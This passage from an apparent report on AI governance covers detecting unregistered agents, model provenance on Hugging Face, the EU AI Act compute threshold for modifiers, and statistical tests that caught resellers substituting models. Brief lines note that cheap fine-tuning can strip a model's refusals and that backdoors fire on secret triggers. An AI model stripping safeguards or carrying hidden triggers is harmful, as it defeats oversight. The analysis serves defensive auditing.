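Canale and Soulis say these conditions were favorable, because they scanned within seconds of starting each agent. Many AI services share internet addresses with unrelated websites, and for those the tool could identify a connection for only one to five minutes. An hourly scan would therefore usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open. The tool found an intermittently working agent in about one scan in three. Scanning more often would help, but it would also produce a more detailed record of each employee's day.

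Code scanning suits AI that a company builds into its own products, because the call to a model has to appear somewhere in the code. It can miss a script that an analyst keeps on a laptop, because the script may never enter the company's code repository. *AI Trust OS* (2026) proposes a related method, which reads the records that AI applications send to monitoring platforms and adds any unknown system to the register. This would replace developers' declarations with evidence of what is running. But it can only find systems that somebody has connected to a monitoring platform, and developers who connect their systems are probably more likely than most to register them.

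Identity and access logs are better at finding meeting assistants and other tools that staff connect to company accounts, because clicking "Allow" normally leaves a record. They work less well for agents. Sharma (2026) writes in *The AI risk that few organizations are governing* that most enterprises can count the human users of their financial systems but few can count the agents. An agent that runs under an employee's login can look like the employee, so the company has to know about the agent before it can interpret the log.

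European law restricts every method that collects data on individuals. Under the GDPR, an employer needs a legal basis for the monitoring, must tell employees about it and may collect only what the purpose requires. It usually cannot rely on consent, because employees are rarely free to refuse. Canale and Soulis conclude that a company should expect to carry out a data protection impact assessment before scanning every laptop every hour. In France, an employer with at least fifty staff must also consult the works council before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' activity.

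Agent Detector's hourly findings add up to a timeline of when a person works with an agent, even though it does not read prompts or files. When it finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice, so employees learn that the company has a policy and is scanning. Microsoft's deployment guidance for its own agent discovery describes scans that run without notifying users. Silent scans may give a more accurate first count, because employees have no reason to move to another device. In France, though, the employer would have to tell staff before scanning began.

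### What companies say about their own visibility

In September 2026, EY (2026) published a survey of senior AI executives and concluded that controls were not keeping pace with deployment. The respondents were 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than a billion dollars, according to *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026). Of these, 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy, and 26% said their company could not detect unauthorized AI agents in its systems. At least 24% therefore reported having a policy but being unable to detect unauthorized agents.

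The other 74% may not be able to detect them. Neely's summary does not give the wording of the question, and a respondent might answer yes after buying a detection product, whether or not it works. The Agent Detector test suggests that many such products would miss home-made agents. Even if EY had drawn its 202 respondents at random, the figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. EY also has a commercial interest, since it sells the kind of help recommended in the findings. *Know Your AI* (2023), a page on EY's site, advertises its AI accountability service.

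Other surveys of executives have the same weakness. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), commissioned by the data-management vendor AvePoint, surveyed 750 leaders responsible for information management, security or AI. The share who could not determine whether employees used unsanctioned AI tools rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026, and 21.1% could not determine whether they used unsanctioned agents. The survey can't show whether companies lost track of their AI as its use spread or became more honest about what they never knew.

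Companies look worse when survey questions set a stricter standard. EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders and found that only 6% could monitor, detect problems and recover across most or all of their agents, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). In a survey of 235 security chiefs by Cybersecurity Insiders and Saviynt, which sells identity software, 92% lacked full visibility of the AI identities in their systems, Dataconomy reports. Hardly any security chief could claim "full" visibility. Three-quarters of those surveyed had discovered unauthorized AI tools with credentials or elevated access that nobody was monitoring. This result is more useful because it describes what respondents found and depends less on how they rate themselves.

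Employees report workplace AI policies less often than executives do. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), an academic study of privacy and ChatGPT at work, asked participants, "To what extent does your employer impose policies on the use of ChatGPT?" Of the 224 participants in its comparison, 103 (46%) reported that their organization had policies, compared with 98% in EY's survey. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because EY surveyed executives at large companies and asked about AI governance in general. But some of the gap may also come from employees who have never heard of their company's policy.

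### Share of what?

Security vendors publish much higher figures, often from their own customers' systems. Adebayo reports that Reco, which sells AI security software, found that 80% of the AI tools it observed operated without IT oversight. These vendors' customers are not a random sample of companies, and the vendors benefit from high figures.

The figure also counts tools, so it doesn't show how many people use unapproved AI or how much work they do with it. Suppose a company of 1,000 employees has one approved assistant with 800 users and four unapproved tools with ten users each. Then 80% of its tools lack oversight, but at most 4% of its staff use them. If the four small tools were approved and the assistant was not, only 20% of the tools would lack oversight, but 80% of the staff would be using unapproved AI.

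Reco's other main figure, 414 unsanctioned tools per 1,000 employees at small companies, has a similar problem. At that rate, a firm of 50 people would have about 21 tools, which is still a lot for a small firm to review. But the rate doesn't mean that 41% of employees use an unsanctioned tool, because one person may have installed several.

Other surveys use different denominators. In an EY poll of 500 US technology leaders, 52% of department-level AI initiatives had no formal approval or oversight, according to *The Velocity Paradox*. In the same poll, 45% of executives said their organization had a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data through unauthorized AI tools in the past year (EY (2026) combines confirmed and suspected leaks in one figure). The first percentage is a share of projects and the second a share of respondents. The share of tools is a fair measure of how many entries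 an inventory is missing. To estimate harm, a company would also need to weight each tool by what people do with it and what data they give it, and none of these counts does that.

### Do the frameworks cover unsanctioned use?

Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, rated five frameworks against ten causes of failure in government bodies. The frameworks were NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, the ISO standards for AI management (42001) and information security (27001), and COBIT, a framework for governing corporate IT. All five received "none" on shadow AI, meaning they had no relevant provision. A "partial" rating meant relevant general guidance that an organization would have to adapt substantially, and "full" meant explicit operational controls.

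That rating is too harsh by the researchers' own definitions. GOVERN 1.6, the inventory provision in the AI Risk Management Framework, is at least relevant general guidance for finding unregistered systems. The Cybersecurity Framework's outcome PR.PS-05 covers preventing the installation and execution of unauthorized software. It plainly applies to an agent on a laptop, though it would not stop anyone from opening a chatbot in a browser. ISO 27001 requires an inventory of information and associated assets. Salahuddin and colleagues object that consumer AI tools do not appear on standard asset registers, but that is a fault in how organizations keep the registers.

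They were also more generous elsewhere in the same table, where they rated all five frameworks "partial" on the lack of any unit accountable for employees' AI use because each framework covers accountability in general terms. By that standard, general provisions on inventories and unauthorized software should have earned a "partial" for shadow AI.

Other details suggest a hasty reading of the frameworks. The paper correctly lists the four functions of the AI Risk Management Framework but then mentions an "Explain function", which does not exist. It cites a provision of that framework as GV.OC-04, which is a Cybersecurity Framework code. It also places a ministry whose staff use consumer AI outside the scope of ISO 42001, although the standard covers organizations that use AI products as well as those that provide them. The researchers describe their ratings as analytical judgments and did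 not use a formal coding process.

A narrower version of their finding is still correct. None of the five contains a control specifically for employees' unsanctioned use of AI, such as a required method of detection or a register of approved tools. An organization can build such a control from the general provisions, but it must decide for itself how to look for AI, how often, and how much monitoring of its staff is acceptable.

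### The case against a complete list

*Project Zero for AI Governance*, an article from the US law firm Lowenstein, argues that companies should map where AI makes or influences decisions before trying to list where AI exists. After something goes wrong, a court or regulator will ask how a particular outcome came about, on what data and under whose authority, and a list of AI systems doesn't contain this information.

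Its example is a customer support department where one AI tool drafts replies, another model ranks customers by priority, and a software robot issues refunds. An inventory could list all three accurately without showing that together they determine who gets money back. Lowenstein advises companies to choose three to five decisions that affect customers or employees in regulated or sensitive areas, and map those completely before moving on. For each one, the company should be able to trace where the decision begins, which models it uses, what they did and who is accountable.

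Canale and Soulis give a further reason to doubt that any list can be complete, although they use it to argue for better detection. Agents write scripts and set up automations, and some of those can create more. Their model of the number of unapproved tools, X, from one month to the next is:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X(t) + ρ · A(t)

Here δ is the share of tools that the company retires or users abandon each month. φ is the share of tools that can create other tools, and σ is the rate at which they do so. A is the number of employees using unapproved agents, each of whom creates ρ tools a month. If σφ is larger than δ, the number of unapproved tools grows exponentially. In one illustration, ρ is 0.5 and σφ is 0.10. The number then grows without limit if δ is 5%, but settles at ten unapproved tools per employee if δ is 15%. Nobody has measured σ, and the researchers do not say that any company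 has crossed the threshold. But even the stable case would leave a company of 1,000 people with 10,000 small tools, far too many to give each one an owner and a risk assessment.

Starting from decisions is useful for meeting the AI Act's high-risk duties, because the Act lists high-risk systems largely by use. A company may not know which chatbots its staff use, but it can identify the decisions they make, such as whom to hire. If it asks recruiters how they choose whom to interview, it has a fair chance of finding any who paste CVs into a chatbot, provided they don't expect to be punished for saying so.

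The approach works less well for leaks. The Samsung employees who uploaded source code were not making a consequential decision about anyone, so a map of hiring, credit and refund decisions would have missed their uploads. The approach also doesn't help much with the duty to support AI literacy, which covers every AI system that staff use on the employer's behalf. Lowenstein does expect companies to find new decisions as their monitoring improves, and one of its later questions is whether a company can identify every AI system that touches its data.

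So the disagreement is mostly about what to examine first and how closely. A company can examine a few consequential decisions closely and use methods that take less work for everything else, such as counting each department's visits to AI services from network logs, without naming anyone. Those counts would show which departments to ask first, though not who owns each system or how risky it is.

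## Knowing which model a system runs and where it came from

An inventory entry for a CV screener can list the product's name, its vendor and the manager responsible for it without identifying the model inside. Network logs don't help much, since they show which service a computer contacted but not which model produced the response. An organization also needs the model's provenance, including its version, its maker and the earlier models it derives from.

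A record of which model each system runs and where that model came from matters most when someone finds a flaw in a model, because every system built on it may share the flaw. A model's provenance also determines which license conditions apply to it and, in the EU, can determine who answers to the regulator after someone alters it.

### When altering a model makes a company its provider

The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and on providers of the systems built on them. Companies often train such a model further. The Act does not specify when this makes them the provider of the modified model, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a test.

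A modifier becomes a provider only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risks that come with the most capable models). Because this is hard to judge directly, the European Commission's (2025) rule of thumb is that a modifier becomes a provider if its own training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. Computation is measured in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

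For many language models, the Commission accepts this estimate of training computation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes in training.

One of the Commission's sample models has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The threshold is a third of that, or about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. If the vendor of a CV screener trains this model further on 200,000 old applications of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times, it trains on 600 million tokens and uses about 6.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, one twenty-thousandth of the threshold. Because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, the comparison depends only on the number of tokens, and the vendor would have to train on 12 trillion to reach the threshold.

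This vendor can tell without precise figures that it falls below the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold, but expects more to do so as companies use more computation to modify models.

Someone who modifies a model may not know how much computation the original took, perhaps because its maker never published the figure. If they cannot estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For most models, this is a third of the 10²³ FLOP above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose. For models with systemic risk, it is a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the Act presumes that a model is among the most capable.

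Suppose another company trains the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on a further 5 trillion tokens. This takes about 5.1 × 10²² FLOP, or 14% of the original's computation, which is well below the threshold that applies if the company knows the original figure. If it doesn't, the fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP applies, and the further training makes the company a provider.

If the original model's training compute is above the fixed level, not knowing that figure lowers the threshold, which gives companies a reason to find out. Even the fallback requires some knowledge of the model's origin, because the modifier has to know whether the original carries systemic risk to tell which of two fixed thresholds applies, and these differ by a factor of 100. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, properly assessing a modification presumes that the model's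 scope and the provider's role are already clear.

The Act's information duties only partly supply that knowledge. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a model's provider must give companies that build on it documents covering its architecture and parameters, and the type and origin of its training data. Information about computing resources goes in a separate set of documents for the authorities. A modifier could therefore learn P from its supplier but not D or C. Providers of free and open-source models, which anyone can download and retrain, are exempt from both sets of documents unless the model carries systemic risk. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) says that providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

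The test also has a gap when several companies modify a model in turn. If three companies each add a fifth of the original's computation, together they add 60%, but none of them exceeds a third, so by this criterion none becomes the provider of the resulting model. The Commission's section on modifiers is written for one modifier and one original, and gives no rule for successive modifications.

A more basic weakness is that the amount of computation used to modify a model doesn't show how much its behavior has changed. A short training run can remove a model's refusals of dangerous requests at negligible cost. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge says the significance of a change is still judged case by case, with the one-third figure as a general presumption. The Commission's FAQ is more reassuring. It says modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, specifically when they pass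 one-third, though neither document binds the courts.

Passing the threshold usually has modest consequences, because the new provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model carries systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the Commission and continuously assess and reduce that risk. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers where those are not enough.

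### How downloaded models record their origins

Most public models are on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share them. Each model's page has its files and a model card, where the uploader describes the model. The uploader can fill in structured tags at the top of the card, including tags that name the base model and the training datasets.

Uploaders can fine-tune a base model, quantize it (store its parameters less precisely so that it runs on smaller computers), or merge its parameters with those of other models. A model may have gone through several of these steps, each by a different uploader. Tracing it back to the original model means following the tags from page to page, which works only until the first page where the uploader left the tag blank.

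Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the tags of all 1,922,385 models on the site in August 2025. They found that 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named training datasets. The remaining 70% or so that named no base model are not all hiding their origin, since some were trained from scratch and have none to name. The figure for datasets is harder to excuse because every model has training data, although the uploader of a compressed copy may reasonably rely on the base model's page to list the datasets.

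A completed tag may also name a dataset that can't be found. Jewitt and colleagues found 12,514 different dataset names among the models with at least one "like" and their ancestors. They matched 10,193 of these names to a dataset on the site but could not match the rest, nearly one in five.

Their audit focused mainly on permissive licenses, which let anyone reuse a model if they keep the license text and the copyright notice. The notice names the rights holder, so it also provides some record of where the model came from. Of 4,077 models with a permissive label, only 3.2% included both the license text and a notice. The researchers then traced models that included both into applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Of 2,104 links between such a model and an application, 121 (5.75%) preserved the notice.

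That result overstates how much provenance information is lost. The researchers found these applications by searching the applications' code for the model's name, so anyone with access to the code could identify the model. They also searched for the exact wording of each notice, so an application that credited the model in other words counted as a failure. But customers rarely see a product's code, so for them a missing notice removes one of the few clues to which model it runs.

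### What an AI bill of materials contains

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, licenses and software that make up an AI system. The idea comes from software security, where such lists let a company search all its products for a faulty component within minutes. With complete AI bills of materials, a company could likewise search for every system derived from a flawed model.

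*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) tests how close the public record comes to this. It covers the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. A free tool from OWASP, a software security organization, read each model's page, produced a bill of materials and scored its completeness out of 100.

| Category | Maximum points | Average coverage | Examples of fields |
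|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | File format, serial number |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | Purpose, supplier |
| Basic component information | 20 | 82% | Name, version, license |
| Model card | 30 | 20% | Datasets, limitations, safety assessment |
| External references | 10 | 68% | Links to the download page, code and papers |

The tool multiplies each category's coverage by its points, adds up the results and deducts a percentage if important fields are missing. The mean score was 54.31, and every model scored between 46.6 and 68.7.

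A score of 54 is a poor guide to how much a file records about a model's provenance. Every file received the first 20 points, which are for fields that identify the bill of materials itself. Nearly all the files also had a description of the model, but Erfan and colleagues found a meaningful one in only 211 of them, or 0.22%. The fields whose coverage they report do not include the parent model, so a file could score well without recording any ancestry.

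The tool may have caused some of the gaps. None of the 97,940 files had an entry for intended use or ethical considerations. Model cards often have a section on intended use, so a count of zero suggests that the tool failed to extract it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction logic may influence which fields appear.

The finding on datasets is more informative. About 39% of the files listed at least one dataset, compared with 7.1% of models in the audit by Jewitt and colleagues. The two teams used different snapshots and methods, but the most likely reason for most of the difference is that Erfan and colleagues left out the many models that almost nobody downloads. For a company choosing a popular model, 39% is the better guide. Even so, most of the models in use list no training data in a form that software can read.

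### What producers and users do about it

Both the people who publish models and the people who build on them could close these gaps. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 model producers on Hugging Face and 95 developers who had used models from the site in their own software. It reports that 27.9% of the producers and 31.4% of the developers traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. Elsewhere, it describes the same figures as the shares who had been able to trace lineage, which confuses whether people do this with whether they can.

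Most respondents who checked a base model relied on what others had written about it. Among producers, 60% used tags and model cards, 56% used academic publications and 48% went by the reputation of the organization behind the model. Only 24% inspected the model technically, for instance by examining its parameters. All four shares were lower among users, and only 15% of them made a technical check, so few people can notice when a tag is wrong.

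When asked about obstacles, 54% of producers and 42% of users said the information was scattered across different sites, while 40% of producers and 45% of users said creators had not documented the base model. Producers mostly blamed lack of time for their incomplete documentation. Few said they often withheld information because details of the base model were proprietary, which suggests that most gaps come from haste rather than concealment.

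The survey also asked what people do when they suspect a parent model has a flaw. Both groups relied more on testing their own model's behavior than on tracing dependencies. Testing is sensible when the lineage is missing, and it can reveal some flaws. It works poorly for a backdoor, which changes a model's behavior only when a secret trigger appears in the input, or for a dataset that turns out to be unlawful.

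These percentages are rough because about 7% of the invited producers and 5% of the invited users took part, and people who care about documentation were probably more likely to respond.

### Guessing the missing entries

If uploaders leave the tags blank, software may be able to infer them from the model's files. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this, called SemFin. It relies on the configuration file, a short list of settings that common software needs to load a model. Uploaders can skip the model card, but a model often won't run without this file.

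The settings in the file change in regular ways when someone adapts a model. Among the 317,133 language models studied, derived models tended to lose generic settings, such as the one that controls how random the output is, and gain specific ones, such as those for quantization. SemFin combines the names of the settings with the tags on the model's page, and trained classifiers use this pattern to predict missing information.

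SemFin correctly predicted a model's type in 97.7% of cases and its task in 91.3%. It also predicts the license, the software library used in training and the method of derivation, such as fine-tuning or merging. Earlier methods guess a model's missing tags from those of related models, and they gave no answer for the 7.5% to 16.6% of models that had too few relatives. SemFin always gives an answer, so its weak guesses look the same as its strong ones.

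The researchers then filled in missing licenses and derivation methods for 167,089 models, which raised the number of chains with every derivation step labeled from 31,795 to 131,788. Most of those chains now include at least one guess, and each additional guess makes an error more likely. If each guess were right 90% of the time, and errors were independent, a chain of three guesses would be entirely correct only 73% of the time. This is accurate enough for a statistical picture of the site, or for suggesting tags to an uploader who can correct them, but not for a company that has to show an auditor where a particular model came from.

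SemFin also doesn't identify the parent. It takes the links between parents and children as given and predicts what kind of link each one is. Sometimes the configuration file contains the parent's name. In the paper's example, the file for a chatbot called rockchatbot includes "microsoft/DialoGPT-small", the name of a Microsoft model. SemFin discards this value because it uses only the names of settings.

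Anyone can edit a line in a text file, but disguising a model's parameters is harder, because a fine-tuned model starts from its parent's parameters and usually stays close to them. A company that has downloaded both models can compare their parameters, provided it already suspects the right parent.

### Hosted models as a statistical problem

Many organizations never download a model. They send requests over the internet to an endpoint, an address where a supplier's computers run the model and return its answers. The customer sees only a model name and the answers, not the model's parameters or configuration file.

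Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. A single odd answer therefore can't prove that an endpoint is running a different model from the one advertised, and a tester has to compare distributions of answers instead. For a fixed set of prompts, let P be the distribution of answers from the advertised model and Q the distribution from the endpoint. The tester collects samples from both and checks whether they are too different to have come from the same distribution. This is a two-sample test with the null hypothesis P = Q.

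If the test rejects this hypothesis, the endpoint does not behave like the reference on those prompts. The cause could be a different model, a compressed copy of the right model, a hidden instruction from the supplier, or a different randomness setting. No number of queries can prove that P and Q are the same, so if the test does not reject the hypothesis, the tester has only failed to find a difference with that many samples, on those prompts, at that time.

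Fingerprinting finds which known model an endpoint most resembles. The tester sends selected prompts and compares the answers with a database of answers from known models. This can point to a specific substitute only if that model is in the database. Otherwise, the method still returns the nearest match.

How many queries a test needs depends on how differently the two models answer. The simplest test compares the share of correct answers on an exam. If one model is right with probability p and the other with probability q, a standard formula gives the number of answers needed from each:

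n ≈ 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The constant 7.84 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula assumes that answers are independent. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy for several pairs of endpoints and models. Applying the formula to their figures gives widely different values of n.

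| Exam | Comparison | Accuracy | Answers needed from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google and from resellers | 83.8% and 37.0% | About 13 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% and 3.3% | About 100 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B | 44.6% and 42.9% | About 14,000 |

The last two rows compare the same two models, so the choice of questions alone changes the cost of the test by a factor of more than 100. A customer who tested with science questions could easily mistake Qwen2.5-7B, a small free model, for GPT-4o mini.

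A supplier can also make detection harder by substituting the cheaper model for only some requests. If it did so for one request in ten, the difference in average accuracy would shrink to a tenth, and the mathematics test would need about 15,000 answers instead of 100.

Tests that use the full text of the answers get more information from each query. Zhang and colleagues tried two such tests on six endpoints they had set up, three serving the claimed model and three serving a substitute. They used 100 queries per endpoint for LLMmap, a fingerprinting method, and a separate set of 600 requests for Model Equality Testing, a two-sample test.

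| Method | Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap (fingerprinting) | 3% | 5% |
| Model Equality Testing (two-sample test) | 4.67% | 18.67% |

A few hundred queries are enough for a useful check, at least when the substitute differs from the real model as much as these did. The two-sample test missed more substitutions partly because closely related models can give statistically similar answers. The error rates come from only three kinds of substitution. A supplier who knew about the tests might also recognize the prompts and answer them with the real model.

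The strength of a flag as evidence also depends on the supplier. If half the endpoints in a market served a substituted model, about 97% of the endpoints LLMmap flagged would be real substitutions, given its error rates. If only one in a hundred did, the figure would fall to about a quarter. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence against an anonymous reseller than against a company selling its own model.

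### Twenty-four resold endpoints

Zhang and colleagues audited unofficial resellers they call "shadow APIs". These services sell access to well-known models with their own credentials, do not disclose how they obtain that access, and get around the official provider's regional restrictions. The audit excluded official cloud partners and openly documented intermediaries. Customers use shadow APIs because official access is expensive or because OpenAI, Google or Anthropic does not serve their country.

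The researchers found 17 of these services by searching the code published with academic papers. Of 92 projects from two 2024 conferences that used language models over the internet, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then traced the services' addresses to other projects, which brought the total to 187 papers, most of them already accepted by conferences or journals. Readers of these papers cannot tell whether the named model produced the reported results.

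The team chose three of the services, labeled A, E and H, for detailed tests because they were popular and offered the models it needed. It tested eight models from each, for a total of 24 endpoints. In LLMmap's fingerprinting test, 11 of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the advertised one. Another three matched the advertised model, but their fingerprints were unusually far from the official version's.

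| Advertised model | Reseller | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B, a small open model |
| GPT-4o mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma 2 9B, a small open model |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason at length before answering |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324, a dated version from the same series |
| GPT-4o mini | A | GPT-4o, a larger model |
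| GPT-5 mini | H | GPT-5, a larger model |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A and E | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model |

Chance alone cannot explain 11 mismatches, because with a false alarm rate of 3%, 24 endpoints running the advertised models would typically produce one at most. But only six of the 11 fit the explanation that a reseller charges for an expensive model and runs a cheaper one. In four cases, the match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised. A reseller has little reason to sell GPT-5 at the price of GPT-5 mini, so the method may have mistaken one closely related model for another. With Gemini, the resellers may have redirected an old name to its successor, which might please the customer but would still leave them with the wrong model on record.

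The identities of the substitute models are also uncertain. LLMmap measures the distance between an endpoint's answers and those of each known model. OpenAI's own GPT-5 endpoint was about 13 from its reference, while the two resold endpoints were 21 and 24 from GLM-4-9B. That is a poor match, and the real model may be missing from the database. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as evidence of substitution, not proof, and draw no conclusion about the resellers' intentions.

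The two-sample test gave broadly similar results. If all 24 endpoints had been faithful, it should have flagged about one by chance. It flagged 11 with mathematics questions and 16 with science questions, so the results depended considerably on the prompts. Reseller A's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, matched the official fingerprint almost perfectly and passed the test on mathematics but failed it on science.

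Gemini 2.5 Flash is the most puzzling case. All three resellers' versions matched the right fingerprint and passed the two-sample test on mathematics. On the medical exam, however, their accuracy was about 37%, compared with 84% from Google's own service. They also agreed with Google's answers at nearly identical rates, between 49.57% and 49.65% of questions. The resellers may all have bought from the same supplier or shared a setting that cut answers short, but the researchers could not determine the cause. A hospital using such an endpoint could get much less accurate answers even though the model was genuine.

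These results apply to three resellers during one period, and the researchers do not extend them to the other 14 services. The study provides no evidence that official providers swap models in this way. The official endpoints were the reference for every test, and LLMmap correctly identified all eight.

### When an official model changes

An official service can still change without the customer noticing. Many providers offer a model under both a dated name, which refers to one fixed version, and a general name, which always refers to the current version. Updating the model behind a general name is therefore part of the service offered. The study by Zhang and colleagues, for example, lists OpenAI's GPT-5 as "gpt-5-2025-08-07" but DeepSeek's model only as "deepseek-chat".

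A statistical test cannot distinguish such an update from fraud, because in both cases today's answers come from a different distribution than last month's. A provider breaks its promise if it runs a cheap model under the name of an expensive one, but not if it updates the model behind a general name. The case is less clear when a provider changes the safety filters or hardware behind a model name that includes a date and regards the model as unchanged.

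EU law makes version changes even easier to miss. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the first large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after the model goes on sale. A provider that retrains its model every month therefore still has one model, legally. The provider must keep the documentation up to date, but a customer who correctly records the model's legal identity may not know which version was used for a particular decision.

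Customers can test whether a provider has changed the model behind its official service. Testers can compare a reseller's endpoint with the official service, but they can compare the official service only with its own earlier answers. When an organization approves a system, it can save several hundred answers to a fixed set of prompts, then repeat the prompts every month and run a two-sample test comparing the new answers with the saved ones. If it doesn't save answers at the start, it can't collect them after the provider withdraws the old version.

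Users of shadow APIs often turn to a reseller because they have no official access, so they have no official answers to compare with the reseller's. To check the model, they would need someone in another country to collect reference answers from the official API, or a published database of model fingerprints.

### What a contract can tell a deployer

Most deployers will never run such tests and will rely on what their suppliers tell them. A contract can establish who the supplier is, which model it promises to run and whether it must announce changes, but not whether the supplier does what it promised. Still, a deployer who reads the paperwork closely can often tell which kind of supplier it is dealing with before sending any queries.

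Zhang and colleagues distinguish documented sales channels from shadow APIs only by outward signs. A documented channel discloses where its access comes from, has a registered company behind it and publishes terms of service. Of the 17 shadow APIs, 15 belonged to individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, and only one had a valid corporate registration. Four had shut down before the researchers finished writing. A promise from such a supplier offers little protection, because a customer who discovers a substitution may find nobody to hold responsible.

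When an employer deploys a CV screener bought as a finished product, the Act does not require the vendor to say which base model it uses, so the employer has to ask for this in the contract. Useful terms would be the model's name and dated version, advance notice of any change, how the vendor accesses the model, and permission to run tests.

A vendor can answer honestly and still be wrong. One that fine-tunes a downloaded model knows only what the previous uploader wrote in the tags, and one that buys from a reseller may mistakenly believe it is running GPT-5. The clause about the access route is therefore useful, because an employer can check in a few minutes whether an intermediary is an official partner, whereas checking the model itself takes hundreds of queries and someone who can interpret the results.

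## Knowing which data a system uses and can reach

Two employers can buy the same CV screener, with the same model version, and give it access to very different data. One sends it only the CVs that applicants upload, while the other has connected it to the personnel database, so it can also open sickness records. A record of the model's provenance would be identical for both.

### Trained on, reads, could open

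The data that trained a system, the data it reads in operation and the data it could open if someone asked can differ enormously in size. An office assistant may be trained on trillions of words that it cannot look up, read five documents to answer a question, and have permission to open a million others.

| Question | Answer for the CV screener | Who is best placed to know | Duties that presuppose an answer |
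|---|---|---|---|
| Which data trained it? | The base model's training text, plus past hiring decisions | The vendor and the base model's maker | AI Act, Art. 10; GDPR rules on purpose and erasure |
| Which data does it read? | CVs and job descriptions | The employer, and the vendor if it holds the logs | GDPR records of processing and impact assessments; AI Act, Art. 26(4) |
| Which data could it open? | Everything its connection to the personnel database allows | The employer's IT administrators | GDPR impact assessments, data minimisation and security |

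The AI Act's most detailed duties on training data are in Article 10, which applies to high-risk systems. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, a provider's data governance must cover the origin of its training, validation and testing data and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. These duties begin in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, eight months later than for hiring tools, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

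A vendor can't tell from the data why it was originally collected. A file of old applications looks the same whether people applied for one vacancy or agreed to let a software company learn from their CVs. Somebody has to record the purpose at the time of collection and pass it on, but a vendor that starts from a downloaded model often doesn't even get a list of the datasets it was trained on.

Article 30 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires a record of how personal data is used. The record must state the purposes, the categories of people and data, the recipients and, where possible, the planned time limits for erasure. An entry for recruitment can meet these requirements without naming a database, so it wouldn't show that the screener can open sickness records.

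Other GDPR duties require more detailed knowledge of the data. An organization can't properly assess a tool's impact without knowing what data it can open. When a person validly asks for erasure, the organization has to find their data wherever it is. It must also notify everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

### How organizations trace data

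Data lineage is the record of where data came from, how it was changed and where it went. Recording it starts with a catalog of databases, files and models. Meta (2025) describes building its own in three steps: listing every asset, recording its structure, and labeling its contents. The labels are necessary because names can mislead. In Meta's example, a column called "identity" holds people's religion. Meta took several years to complete the catalog, which covers millions of assets.

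A catalog shows what data exists but not how it moves. Software can trace that movement by analyzing a program's code, watching the program run, or reading the logs of database commands. A logged command that fills one table from another shows a link between the two, sometimes column by column. For AI, Meta's tools read the settings of each training job, which name the input tables and the resulting model.

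Watching a program run means comparing its inputs with its outputs. Meta illustrates this with the religion field in Facebook's dating service. If a user enters "Atheist" and a log receives "Atheist", the values match exactly. If a user enters "Buddhist" and the log receives a longer record containing that word, the software can still find it. But if a program turns a list of two religions into the number 2, nothing matches, and a person has to review the possible link.

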